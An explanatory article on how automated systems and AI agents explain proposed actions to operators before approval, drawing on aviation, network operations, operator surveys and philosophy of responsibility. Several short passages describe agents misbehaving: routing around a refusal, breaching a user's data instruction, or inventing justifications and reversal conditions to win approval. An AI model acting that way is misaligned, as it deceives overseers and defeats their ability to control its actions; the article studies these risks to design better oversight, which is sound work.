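# Explaining automated recommendations to human operators before they approve an action

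## How approval before action works and what an explanation can contain

In approval before action, an automated system proposes an action and may not take it until a person consents. Aircraft flight computers, network controllers and AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as a command line or email) work this way at least some of the time. The person, called the operator, is responsible for the running system and can approve, change or refuse the proposed action. An explanation is whatever the operator sees about the proposal beyond the action itself, such as the reason for it or the expected result. Designers add explanations to help operators tell good proposals from bad ones, but an explanation may instead just make operators approve more often. An observer can easily confuse the two effects.

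Suppose an automated system in a network operations centre detects packet loss on the main link between two data centres, meaning that some data sent over the link never arrives. The engineer on duty receives a request to approve two steps: reroute the traffic onto a backup link, and restore one router's configuration to the previous evening's version. Customers will stop losing connections within a minute or so if the diagnosis is right. If it is wrong, the backup link may be too small for the load, or the old configuration may wipe out a change that another team needed. Mistakes of this kind can cause very large outages. *NetArena* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that manage networks, cites Meta's outage of October 2021, when faulty configuration changes to backbone routers cut communication between data centres and took the company's services down worldwide.

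### Four ways to divide the decision

The network system could run under any of four arrangements. It could only advise, leaving the engineer to type the commands. It could act once the engineer approves. It could announce the change and carry it out unless the engineer vetoes it in time. Or it could act alone. Scales of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles that set out ten levels of automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) printed a later version in *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard, which the FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) has since replaced. At the lowest level of that version, the system gives no help. At the next three, it offers a full set of options, a short list, or a single suggestion. Approval and veto take one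 level each. At the top four levels the system acts alone, and the levels differ only in whether and when it informs the user. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers in the 2003 chapter to go no further than a suggestion, which in the example would leave the engineer to make the change by hand.

Aviation researchers call approval before action "management by consent" and the veto arrangement "management by exception". *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA guide (Billings, 1991), uses both terms and gives the Airbus A320 as an example of consent, because it would not begin a programmed descent from cruise altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. The two arrangements have different results when the operator does nothing. If the engineer is busy with another alarm, a system that needs approval lets the packet loss continue, while a system that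 waits only for a veto goes ahead with the rollback, whether or not it is the right fix. Billings liked consent, which operators also tend to prefer, because it keeps pilots aware of what the system is about to do and gives them a moment to intervene. He insisted that the consent be informed, and thought researchers still had to find out how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory".

The same worry arises with AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only for consequential actions, or when it fails or reaches a risky state. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts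 the same five levels and traces the practice of grading autonomy back to Sheridan and Verplank.

Deployed products often let a system move between levels of autonomy. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a network-repair system whose levels run from giving advice, through acting with prior approval, to acting without human involvement. A low rate of human overrides is one of five measures that count toward moving an agent up a level, along with its success rate and how often its changes need rolling back. Microsoft's *Run modes*, the documentation for an agent that looks after cloud services, recommends that customers start with approval, watch for two to four weeks, and then let the agent act alone in the situations where they consistently approve. Both treat past approvals as evidence that the system should be given more freedom. This inference is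 sound only if somebody was judging the proposals, because an engineer who approves every request without checking it leaves the same record as a careful engineer whose system never erred.

### What the prompt can show the engineer

Approval is one step in a longer process, which *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) describes as validation and authorisation, then execution through the network's existing control systems, then monitoring, rollback and record-keeping. This process already produces much of what an explanation can contain. Before it acts, Malik's system estimates which services and customers would suffer if the action failed, and saves a copy of the device's configuration so that it can restore it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) has the language model gather evidence, propose the smallest sufficient change,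 and write down the preconditions and how to reverse the change. The designer must choose how much of this to show the operator.

| Content | Question it answers | In the network example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | What will run, and where? | Both commands, with the router, the backup link and the configuration version |
| Reason | Why this action? | Loss began four minutes after a configuration change on this router |
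| Supporting evidence | How can I check that? | The loss graph, the router's error log, the record of the change |
| Predicted effect | What happens if I approve? | Loss stops within a minute; the backup link runs at 85% of capacity |
| Alternatives | Why not something else? | Reroute now and leave the configuration until morning |
| Uncertainty | How likely is this to be wrong? | 80% confidence in the diagnosis; one monitoring probe is silent |
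| Way to undo it | What if it goes badly? | A saved copy of the current configuration, which takes two minutes to restore |
| Instructions and history | Does this break a rule, given what came before? | A ban on changes to this router until Monday |

The sample prompt in Microsoft's documentation shows three things above the Approve and Deny buttons: a diagnosis (high memory use is slowing a service), a proposed action (a restart), and the expected downtime (30 to 60 seconds). An operator who doubts the memory diagnosis would have to look elsewhere for the evidence.

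Sorting explanations by the question they answer is an established method. *Questioning the AI* (2020) introduced a bank of questions that users put to AI systems, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) describes its nine categories, which include input, output, performance, why, why not and what if. "Why" is harder to answer than it looks because people usually ask it after a surprise, when they want to know why what they expected did not happen. An engineer who suspected a damaged cable needs to know what rules the cable out, and learns little from a list of facts that point to the configuration.

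Researchers who run experiments with operators use a coarser scale called transparency, which describes how much of the automation's reasoning and predictions the display shows. Many rely on a 2014 model by Chen and colleagues. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) summarises its three levels as the system's goals and actions, its reasoning, and its projections of what will happen. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) adds that reasoning includes the constraints the system took into account, and that projections include figures such as a success rate. A related scheme, described in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024), labels the reasoning "why" and groups predictions and uncertainty under "what next". A display with high transparency therefore combines several rows of the table, so an experiment that compares high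 with low transparency cannot always show which row made the difference.

The last row matters most for AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the breach. In the network example, the rollback would be just as misleading if the agent had overwritten the saved configuration an hour earlier. Hossain and colleagues also want the permission prompt, in which an agent asks a person to allow one action, to take the command from a trusted record of what will run, because the agent's paraphrase may differ from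 that record.

A full explanation takes time to read, and packets are dropping while the engineer reads it. The FAA chapter recommends a short explanation with more detail on request, an estimate of certainty and the basis for it, and access to the underlying data, but no more information than the task needs. It doesn't specify how to determine how much a given task needs.

### Two approval rates

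Whether an explanation helps depends on what operators do with sound proposals as well as harmful ones. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that operators approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the same measure for sound proposals. Hossain and colleagues report both rates because an interface can lower the unsafe rate simply by making operators reject everything.

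Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well an engineer reviews proposals when most of them are sound. Suppose the network system makes 100 proposals over a few months, and 10 of them would do harm. An engineer who approves everything is right 90 times but stops none of the harmful proposals, so the unsafe and legitimate approval rates are both 100%. A colleague who reads each request and rejects 8 of the 10 harmful proposals, along with 9 of the 90 sound ones, is right 89 times. The colleague's unsafe approval rate is 20%, and their legitimate approval rate is 90%.

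### Telling good from bad, or just saying yes

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why approval rates change. The engineer may become better or worse at telling harmful proposals from sound ones, or may need more or less suspicion to reject a proposal. In this model, each request raises some suspicion in the engineer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve around a low value for sound proposals and around a higher value for harmful ones, and the two curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between their peaks, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the engineer cannot tell the two kinds of proposal apart. The criterion, c, describes where the threshold sits.

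Nobody can see the curves, but the rejection rates are enough to estimate both quantities, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out:

d' = z(share of bad proposals rejected) − z(share of good proposals rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of bad proposals rejected) + z(share of good proposals rejected)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. For the careful colleague, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, which makes d' about 2.1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same measures to overseers who accept or reject recommendations. The lower an overseer's c, the more readily they reject a recommendation.

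Give the colleague an explanation with each request, and two quite different things might follow.

| | Harmful rejected (of 10) | Sound rejected (of 90) | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Right decisions (of 100) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 9 | 20% | 90% | 89 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Explanation that reassures | 5 | 2 | 50% | 98% | 93 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Explanation that exposes faults | 9 | 5 | 10% | 94% | 94 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

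The reassuring explanation raises accuracy from 89 to 93, but operators approve five harmful changes instead of two. It shifts their threshold for approval and hardly changes their sensitivity. The explanation that exposes faults improves the approval rates for both sound and harmful changes, which a shift in the threshold alone cannot do.

An explanation that leads a needlessly suspicious engineer to approve more proposals can help even if it doesn't improve sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common harmful proposals are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If there are nine sound proposals for every harmful one and both mistakes are equally bad, the engineer should refuse only when the signs are at least nine times as likely under a harmful proposal as under a sound one. If approving a harmful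 proposal is nine times as bad as refusing a sound one, the required ratio drops to one.

The formulas fail for the engineer who approves everything, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, is to add one half to the number of rejections and one to the number of proposals. With 10 harmful and 90 sound proposals, this correction gives the engineer a d' of about 0.85 despite showing no discernment, only because the two groups differ in size. When there are few harmful proposals, the raw approval rates need checking as well.

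### Reliance and control

Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, as when the engineer approves the rollback and it deletes the other team's change. Underreliance means rejecting a correct one, as when the engineer refuses a sound reroute and customers keep losing connections for another hour.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even evidence that contradicts it. For example, an engineer might approve the rollback even though a graph on the next screen shows that the packet loss began before the configuration change. Because most proposals are sound, an engineer with this habit will usually be right, so the habit can go unnoticed for a long time.

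Retained control means that the operator can refuse, change or stop the action, and uses that power according to their own judgment of the case. The engineer retains control by approving the reroute, delaying the rollback until they can settle the question from the router's log, and staying ready to reverse both. A colleague who presses Approve without reading has the same power to refuse but has not retained control, because they have not judged the case.

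## What operators say they need before they approve

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about three approaches to cockpit automation: management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, their workload was high, or the task was not critical.

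The exception for non-critical tasks is easier to defend than the ones for time pressure and heavy workload. If a pilot lets the automation go ahead with a non-critical task, a mistake will do little harm. When time is short or the workload is heavy, proposals are harder to check and bad ones are no less dangerous.

Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point, though the survey does not show how often. Substantial numbers complained that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Olson and Sarter's 1998 companion study, "As long as I'm in control", helps explain the difficulty. Olson (2001) reports in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking over by hand.

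Olson and Sarter (1999) point out in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* that the 1998 data also showed that pilots and automation can conflict over goals or over how the automation pursues them. An instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft is a conflict over goals. A conflict over implementation arises when the automation does more or less than the pilot expected, or does it in an unwelcome way. In Olson's example, entering a change to a parallel runway on some aircraft also makes the flight computer delete the altitude limits for the approach, and the pilot often doesn't notice. This pilot already knows the reason for the change and needs a list of everything it will alter.

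### Where operations staff draw the line

People who run software services are most protective of production, the live systems that customers use. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in each kind of work, what they did not want it to handle, and why. Of the 101 people who gave substantive answers about infrastructure and operations, about 41% wanted a system that would collect the logs, recent changes and similar past faults into a short brief at the start of an incident.

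Respondents did not want an AI agent to run repairs on production, perform rollbacks or change security policy without human oversight. One doubted that an agent would have "enough background/historical context to make the correct decision". Another would give AI no permission "to do anything but read and alert". Developers who wanted help with maintenance asked for evidence with each recommendation so that approval would not become a rubber stamp.

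In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to draw up 35 guidelines for using AI in software work. A year later they showed the guidelines to 258 other developers, 217 at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer. Participants said whether each guideline was clear, whether it applied to their work, and whether they wanted to adopt it. Eighty-four people rated the guidelines for operations, three of which bear directly on approval. The first mentions a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions.

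| Guideline, in short | Applies to my work | I want to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to write infrastructure configurations, and demand a readable diff before it makes changes | 89% | 94% |
| Use AI for routine operations, and demand its uncertainty and a traceable explanation with every recommendation | 96% | 97% |
| Prohibit AI from changing production, critical infrastructure, security settings or access controls on its own | 91% | 86% |

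The 97% is weaker support for explanations than it looks. The guideline combines a way of using AI with a requirement for it, so a "yes" meant agreeing to both. The percentages also leave out people who were unsure, and nobody had to choose between a fuller explanation and a faster repair. The ban on agents acting alone had less support. One dissenter wanted agents to have their own identities and access to production, as long as a human stayed in control.

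Operators in these studies gave five main kinds of reasons for wanting to decide. An explanation can help with all of them, but in most cases the operator also needs some control over the system.

| Why operators want to decide | What an explanation can supply | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| To catch errors | Evidence to compare with the proposal | Time and access to check it |
| To add local context | A list of the sources the system used | A way to add facts or change the proposal |
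| To answer for the result | Grounds for the decision | The authority to refuse |
| To learn the system's limits | Signs of how it reaches its proposals | Trials in which mistakes are cheap |
| To undo a mistake | Notice of how to reverse the action | A rollback that works |

### Catching errors

One developer in *To Copilot and Beyond* did not want answers without context. If AI gives no reason for a suggestion, the developer wrote, "I also can't tell if it's hallucinating [making things up] or not."

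*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers used explanations to find errors. The controllers watched two experimental agents manage a simulated sector of airspace and commented aloud. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans no further than its next clearance, an instruction such as a new heading or height. The other, Falcon, plans for all the aircraft together. For any chosen aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that the agent treated as limiting what that aircraft could safely do. With Falcon, it also showed the planned routes.

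In one case, Hawk marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speeds differed by 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could not have identified the faulty judgment from the clearance alone. In another case, Hawk kept steering a flight that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, and the controllers could not work out why from the display. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information, but one comment was that "it is a lot to interpret".

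Engineers also found explanations more useful for diagnosing a fault than for judging a fix. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant for incidents on Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. The assistant reads logs and measurements but cannot change anything. It posts a brief with the probable cause, the evidence, recommended fixes and a confidence label. The researchers staged ten faults on a test system, then interviewed six engineers at one company, showing each of them some of the briefs. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the fixes, and one said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it."

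ARGUS's results support the engineers' distinction. It named the correct cause of all ten faults, although reviewers found the diagnosis incomplete in two. The reviewers judged only seven of the ten sets of fixes concrete enough to execute as written. For one fault, ARGUS correctly identified the cause as a software image that did not exist, then recommended a command that would search for it in the wrong registry. An operator therefore needs more than evidence for the diagnosis before approving a repair. In the network example from the previous section, an operator could confirm from a log that the configuration change caused the packet loss and still not know whether a rollback was safe.

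### Adding what the system cannot see

Four of the ARGUS engineers described failures caused by the system's limited access. In one real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes could not fetch an image but missed the underlying cause. A clean-up rule in the company's Amazon cloud account had deleted the image, and ARGUS had no connection to that account. The brief did not reveal this gap. ARGUS lists the sources it consulted and the requests that failed, but an engineer will notice that a source is missing only if they already know it matters.

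An explanation can help an engineer spot missing context, but the engineer has to supply the missing fact and then needs a way to change the proposal. One developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey preferred to make a code change personally if it required knowledge outside the code repository.

The confidence label had a related problem. It measured how complete the evidence was, because Senja and colleagues calculated it from the share of data requests that succeeded and the number of other sources that contributed, such as written procedures and records of similar incidents. Two engineers found this useful, but three either ignored the label under stress or thought it harmful, and those who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct. One warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several proposed that gaps in the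 evidence should lower the label, and that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supported. Almost everyone who rated the operations guideline on uncertainty wanted to adopt it, but these six engineers disagreed about an actual label.

The value of a brief also depended on the reader. An engineer three months into the job could use one to take the next step on an unfamiliar messaging system. The engineers estimated that briefs saved 20 to 30 minutes on such problems and two to five on routine ones. A senior colleague gained little when the alert was familiar. Newcomers may gain the most from an explanation yet be the least able to find fault with it, because they are the least likely to know which local fact is missing.

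### Answering for the result

Some operators want to decide because they will have to answer for what happens. A participant in the guidelines study by Choudhuri and colleagues argued that "a computer cannot be held accountable" and so should never make a management decision. Another operations guideline reserves emergency decisions and messages to stakeholders for humans, and 84% wanted to adopt it. This reason does not depend on how good the AI is. In their earlier paper on the systems developers want, Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers set limits on AI even for tasks they thought it could plausibly handle.

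An explanation gives operators grounds for a decision they may have to defend later, but not the authority to refuse. Olson describes a "double bind" in which a pilot is responsible for a flight but lacks the authority to take every necessary action. The pilot may be physically unable to override the automation, or may be unable to judge a recommendation because its reasoning is too complex. Olson expects pilots who cannot judge an action either to accept it blindly (overreliance) or to interfere with automation that was right (underreliance). An explanation the pilot can follow might reduce both, but it would not help a pilot who understands the problem and cannot override the controls.

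### Learning the limits and being able to undo

The ARGUS engineers would extend the system's permissions step by step as it proved reliable. They would first allow a fixed list of commands, then changes that could only tighten access. They also wanted the system to ask for approval before executing anything, and none proposed full autonomy. The air traffic controllers also judged the agents by their behavior over time. One described an "increasing amount of negativity" as an agent repeated a mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if it does not meet their professional standards. Transparency helped the controllers judge whether an agent deserved their trust, and sometimes they decided it did not.

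Operators can learn a system's limits more safely if its mistakes do no damage. One developer in the guidelines study called a real staging environment, a copy of the live system for testing changes, "crucial" for checking configurations written by AI. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give coding agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 82.2% said an isolated environment made them more willing to grant a request, 81.3% said the same of a clearly limited scope, and 57.0% cited trust in the tool or its vendor, from experience or reputation.

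Familiarity can also make people careless. About a third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried at first, then saw that the requests were similar and "stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference.

Practitioners were also more cautious about actions that are hard to reverse. While 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access, 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 23.4% said they never would. One interviewee's agent asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. This person asks agents to justify any deletion, but prefers to carry out even justified deletions by hand. The interviewee also relies on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files.

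Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission prompt show whether the user can reverse the action and how. That would help an engineer decide, but only if the recovery method works. Refusing a request can also give the user less control than it seems to. The same interviewee refused several requests while debugging with an agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Asked in the survey what they wanted from their agents, 57.9% of respondents chose lasting records or audit logs, 56.1% chose finer control over permissions or resources, and 47.7% chose greater transparency about the agent's activity.

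### What operators say and what they do

People who ask for explanations do not always read them. Four of the six ARGUS engineers found the briefs too dense to use during an incident, and one routinely scrolled past the opening to a summary further down. In the permission survey, 42.1% of practitioners sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or given too much information. Although 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% approved by default.

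Operators' behaviour gives more reason for caution. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Pilots say they want to give consent, but in a flight experiment reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) found that pilots often missed faults in proposals they could have refused.

The samples are also narrow. The two studies by Choudhuri and colleagues started from the same 860 Microsoft developers, so the first does not independently confirm the origin of the guidelines in the second. About 15% of the developers invited to the original survey responded, as did about 8% of those invited at Microsoft a year later. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The six ARGUS engineers may have judged the tool more favorably because it was developed inside their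 own company. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and do not report how many controllers took part.

Many participants had little or no experience approving the actions they discussed. *To Copilot and Beyond* asked developers about systems they wished they had. ARGUS could not act, so the engineers who described how they would widen its permissions had never approved one of its actions. The air traffic controllers only watched Hawk and Falcon. The practitioners in the permission study did answer real requests in their daily work, but 10 of the 18 interviewees had used AI assistants for a year or less.

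## The argument that approval without reasons is not control

Philosophers and computer scientists share operators' concern about who answers for the result, and have developed it into an argument for explanations:

1. Organisations ask for approval so that a person controls the action and can answer for it.
2. To control an action and answer for it, a person needs both power over the outcome and enough understanding of it.
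3. A bare recommendation gives the operator the power without the understanding.
4. The operator must therefore get reasons as well.

The first two steps are convincing. The claim that operators need the system's reasons is weaker, because they can understand a proposal in other ways, and the system's reasons may omit what operators most need to know.

### Why a person should answer for the action

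Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a company whose hiring system rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. If no human took part in the decision, April may have nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues give two reasons to avoid such gaps. First, a manager who faces blame for bad decisions has a motive to make them carefully. Second, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April was harmed by a system that people built and ran, so she should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and make amends.

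She could try to blame the developers or whoever bought the system, but Baum and colleagues doubt that this will often work. With so many contributors, it may be impossible to say who was at fault, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this rejection. They may even have built the least biased system anyone could. A manager who sees each recommendation and can reject it is much easier to identify, as is the engineer on duty when a rollback goes wrong, but being easy to identify does not make someone blameworthy.

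### What the person needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk and derives four conditions that an effective overseer must meet.

| Condition | What it means | How the network engineer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | They can make a real difference to the system or its effects | After a refusal, the system makes the same change by another route |
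| Epistemic access | They know enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it | Nothing shows that another team needs the current configuration |
| Self-control | They can choose any available action and carry it through | They are too exhausted to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | They want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | They only want to clear the queue before going home |

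Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that a responsible person who also has fitting intentions is effective. A lazy engineer who understands the danger of a rollback and approves it anyway is responsible but ineffective. An engineer who could not have known about the other team's change is not responsible for deleting it.

Causal power requires real options. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", but a working one is a real option even if halting a whole production line makes it unattractive to use. Feelings of responsibility also seem to depend on having options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't blame me* that people felt less responsible when an AI left them only one action to select.

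Epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge. How much knowledge is enough depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately set no general level. This weakens the third step of the argument, because an engineer who has watched the router's logs all evening may know enough to judge a one-line proposal, even if a colleague who has just arrived does not.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reach similar requirements from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough to give a person control of a system, since that person might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

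Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those were different. Good results alone do not satisfy this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a network system might propose a rollback after every evening fault because most past evening faults followed configuration changes. It would be right on many evenings without tracking the reason that makes a rollback right. The condition covers the operators as well as the software, so an attentive engineer can supply some of the missing sensitivity, but not by approving every proposal.

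The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must recognise that others may hold them to account for those effects. The condition is not met if these two kinds of understanding are split between different people. For instance, the vendor's programmers may know that the network system has no access to other teams' plans but assume that the customer's engineers will answer for its actions. The engineers may accept that responsibility while believing that the system checks those plans.

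*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a civilian example in which both conditions failed. A ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, denied someone food. Tracking failed because the system took no account of India's constitutional commitment to food, and tracing failed because no particular person could really answer for the refusal.

### What a bare recommendation leaves out

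Baum and colleagues support the third step by pointing out that a person can be responsible for an action under one description but not under another. Suppose someone flips a light switch and, through circumstances nobody could foresee, electrocutes a neighbour. That person is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert, the manager who makes the final hiring decision, follows an unexplained recommendation to reject April, he knows that he is rejecting her but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation that named her race, or her postcode and her historically Black college, could put him in that position.

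Herbert has to learn the hiring system's reason to know what he is doing, because that reason is part of what makes the rejection discriminatory. The network engineer instead needs a list of the rollback's effects. The rollback will delete the other team's change whatever the system's reason for proposing it, and even a full and honest account of the system's reasoning might not mention the deletion.

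Reasons help the engineer more when the system's recommendation conflicts with the engineer's own judgment. In a fuller version of the hiring case, Herbert has already placed April among the top three applicants, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a tendency of people with her qualifications to leave soon for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary either to follow the system or to keep his own ranking. An engineer who suspects a damaged cable is in the same position when the system proposes a rollback without an explanation.

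Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained recommendations create a dilemma, because they are pointless when the human agrees and undermine the human's responsibility when the human disagrees for less than conclusive reasons. The first claim is too strong, since agreement from a second source can reasonably make an unsure engineer more confident. The dilemma also leaves out the engineer who has no opinion yet, perhaps because the alarm went off a minute ago. An unexplained recommendation at least gives that engineer a place to start looking.

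### The cause of a recommendation and its justification

"Why this action?" can mean "What caused the system to recommend it?" or "What justifies it?" Baum and colleagues draw a related distinction between motivating reasons, the considerations a system relied on, and normative reasons, the facts that really count for or against the action.

In the network example, the cause might be that packet loss began four minutes after a configuration change and the system gave this timing more weight than anything else. The justification would be that the change produced the loss, that the old configuration is sound, and that nobody needs the new one.

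An accurate account of how a system chose an action may not be a good case for taking it, and vice versa. The system might recommend a rollback based only on timing, and the rollback might be correct even though an accurate account of the cause would sound weak. Or an AI agent might propose a rollback because its instructions list that step first, then assemble a strong case for it from the logs. That case would misdescribe how the agent chose, but the engineer could still check it and find it sound.

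To decide on tonight's rollback, the engineer mainly needs the justification and the evidence for it. The cause, meaning the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, matters more for settling a disagreement or deciding how far to trust the next proposal. Baum and colleagues therefore ask for the cause, along with the weight and role of each piece of information. The operator can then look for two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement of fact, the system treats the cable as intact and the engineer does not believe it is. In a disagreement of relation, both have the information that the backup link will run at 85% of capacity, but only the engineer treats this as a reason to wait.

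Some systems may have no reasoning that a person could follow. Baum and colleagues reply that explanations of human actions are also simplifications, and suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations for similar cases. This may be useful, but the engineer would then be comparing their reasons with an explanation of the simpler model rather than of the system itself.

### The condition that would reverse the recommendation

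One short way to explain a recommendation is to say what would have changed it, but Baum and colleagues warn that such statements can be ambiguous. For example, "Without yesterday's configuration change, the system would not have proposed a rollback" may be true because the change looked like the source of the fault, or merely because without it there would be nothing to roll back. An engineer who doubts that the change caused the loss needs to know which of these reasons applies.

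Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice involving an AI agent be recorded with the condition under which it would have gone differently, in a form that a third party can test. The record should also include the options, the recommendation and the reason for it, and the agent's confidence with grounds. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the proposal said, and argues that without a reversal condition, an outsider cannot tell a choice from a rubber stamp.

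For the rollback, the condition might be "Do not restore the old configuration if packet loss began before the change." The engineer can check this on one graph. An engineer with automation bias might ignore that graph, but the prompt would now point to it as grounds for refusal.

Writers of these conditions often give the cost of being wrong, which is worth knowing, instead of something the engineer could look for before deciding. Lumbroso checked ten conditions written in real use and found that all ten gave the cost, as in "If this is wrong, we lose two minutes restoring the saved copy."

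An agent trained to win approval could also invent a condition, so Lumbroso proposes a test. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether a given change to the task would reverse the agent's choice. The same model then does the task again without access to the record, once as it was and once with the change. If the reader predicted a reversal and the choice stays the same, the condition may not have affected the original choice. The test suits periodic audits better than live incidents, and Lumbroso has not yet run it. A good score would show only that the records predict the agent's choices. The agent might reliably reverse for a bad reason, and it would never name the other team's needs as a condition if it had no information about them.

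### Knowing enough without being told why

People often act responsibly on expertise they cannot check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the collision avoidance system that makes an aircraft swerve away from another. Pilots can override it, but by default they defer to it in a split-second emergency. Their duty is to check the system beforehand or have others check it, and nobody has to explain the swerve before it happens. Pilots who skip that duty may be responsible for a later collision. If they fulfilled it and the design was faulty, the designers may be responsible.

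Baum and colleagues acknowledge that tracking and tracing can work without explanations. They are less optimistic about assigning responsibility for fully autonomous systems, largely because it may turn out that nobody who built or checked the system is responsible. The two accounts also make the operator answerable for different things. An engineer who approves an unexplained rollback from a well-tested system can answer for relying on that system, but hardly for judging that this rollback was right. If the organisation only needs someone to answer for relying on the system, it could ask for that approval once, before deployment, and drop the individual approvals.

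Another objection is that Herbert could side with whoever has the better track record. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes works, but reply that the two records may be equally good and that in hiring it is hard to establish who was right. Network faults are easier to score, since packet loss either stops or continues, although a deleted change may go unnoticed for weeks. The larger difficulty is that a track record supports every proposal of the same kind equally. If 90 of 100 past proposals were sound, the engineer has a good reason to approve the next one but cannot tell whether it is one of the harmful ones. An engineer who follows the record alone will approve every proposal and catch none of the harmful ones, which is a sensitivity of zero.

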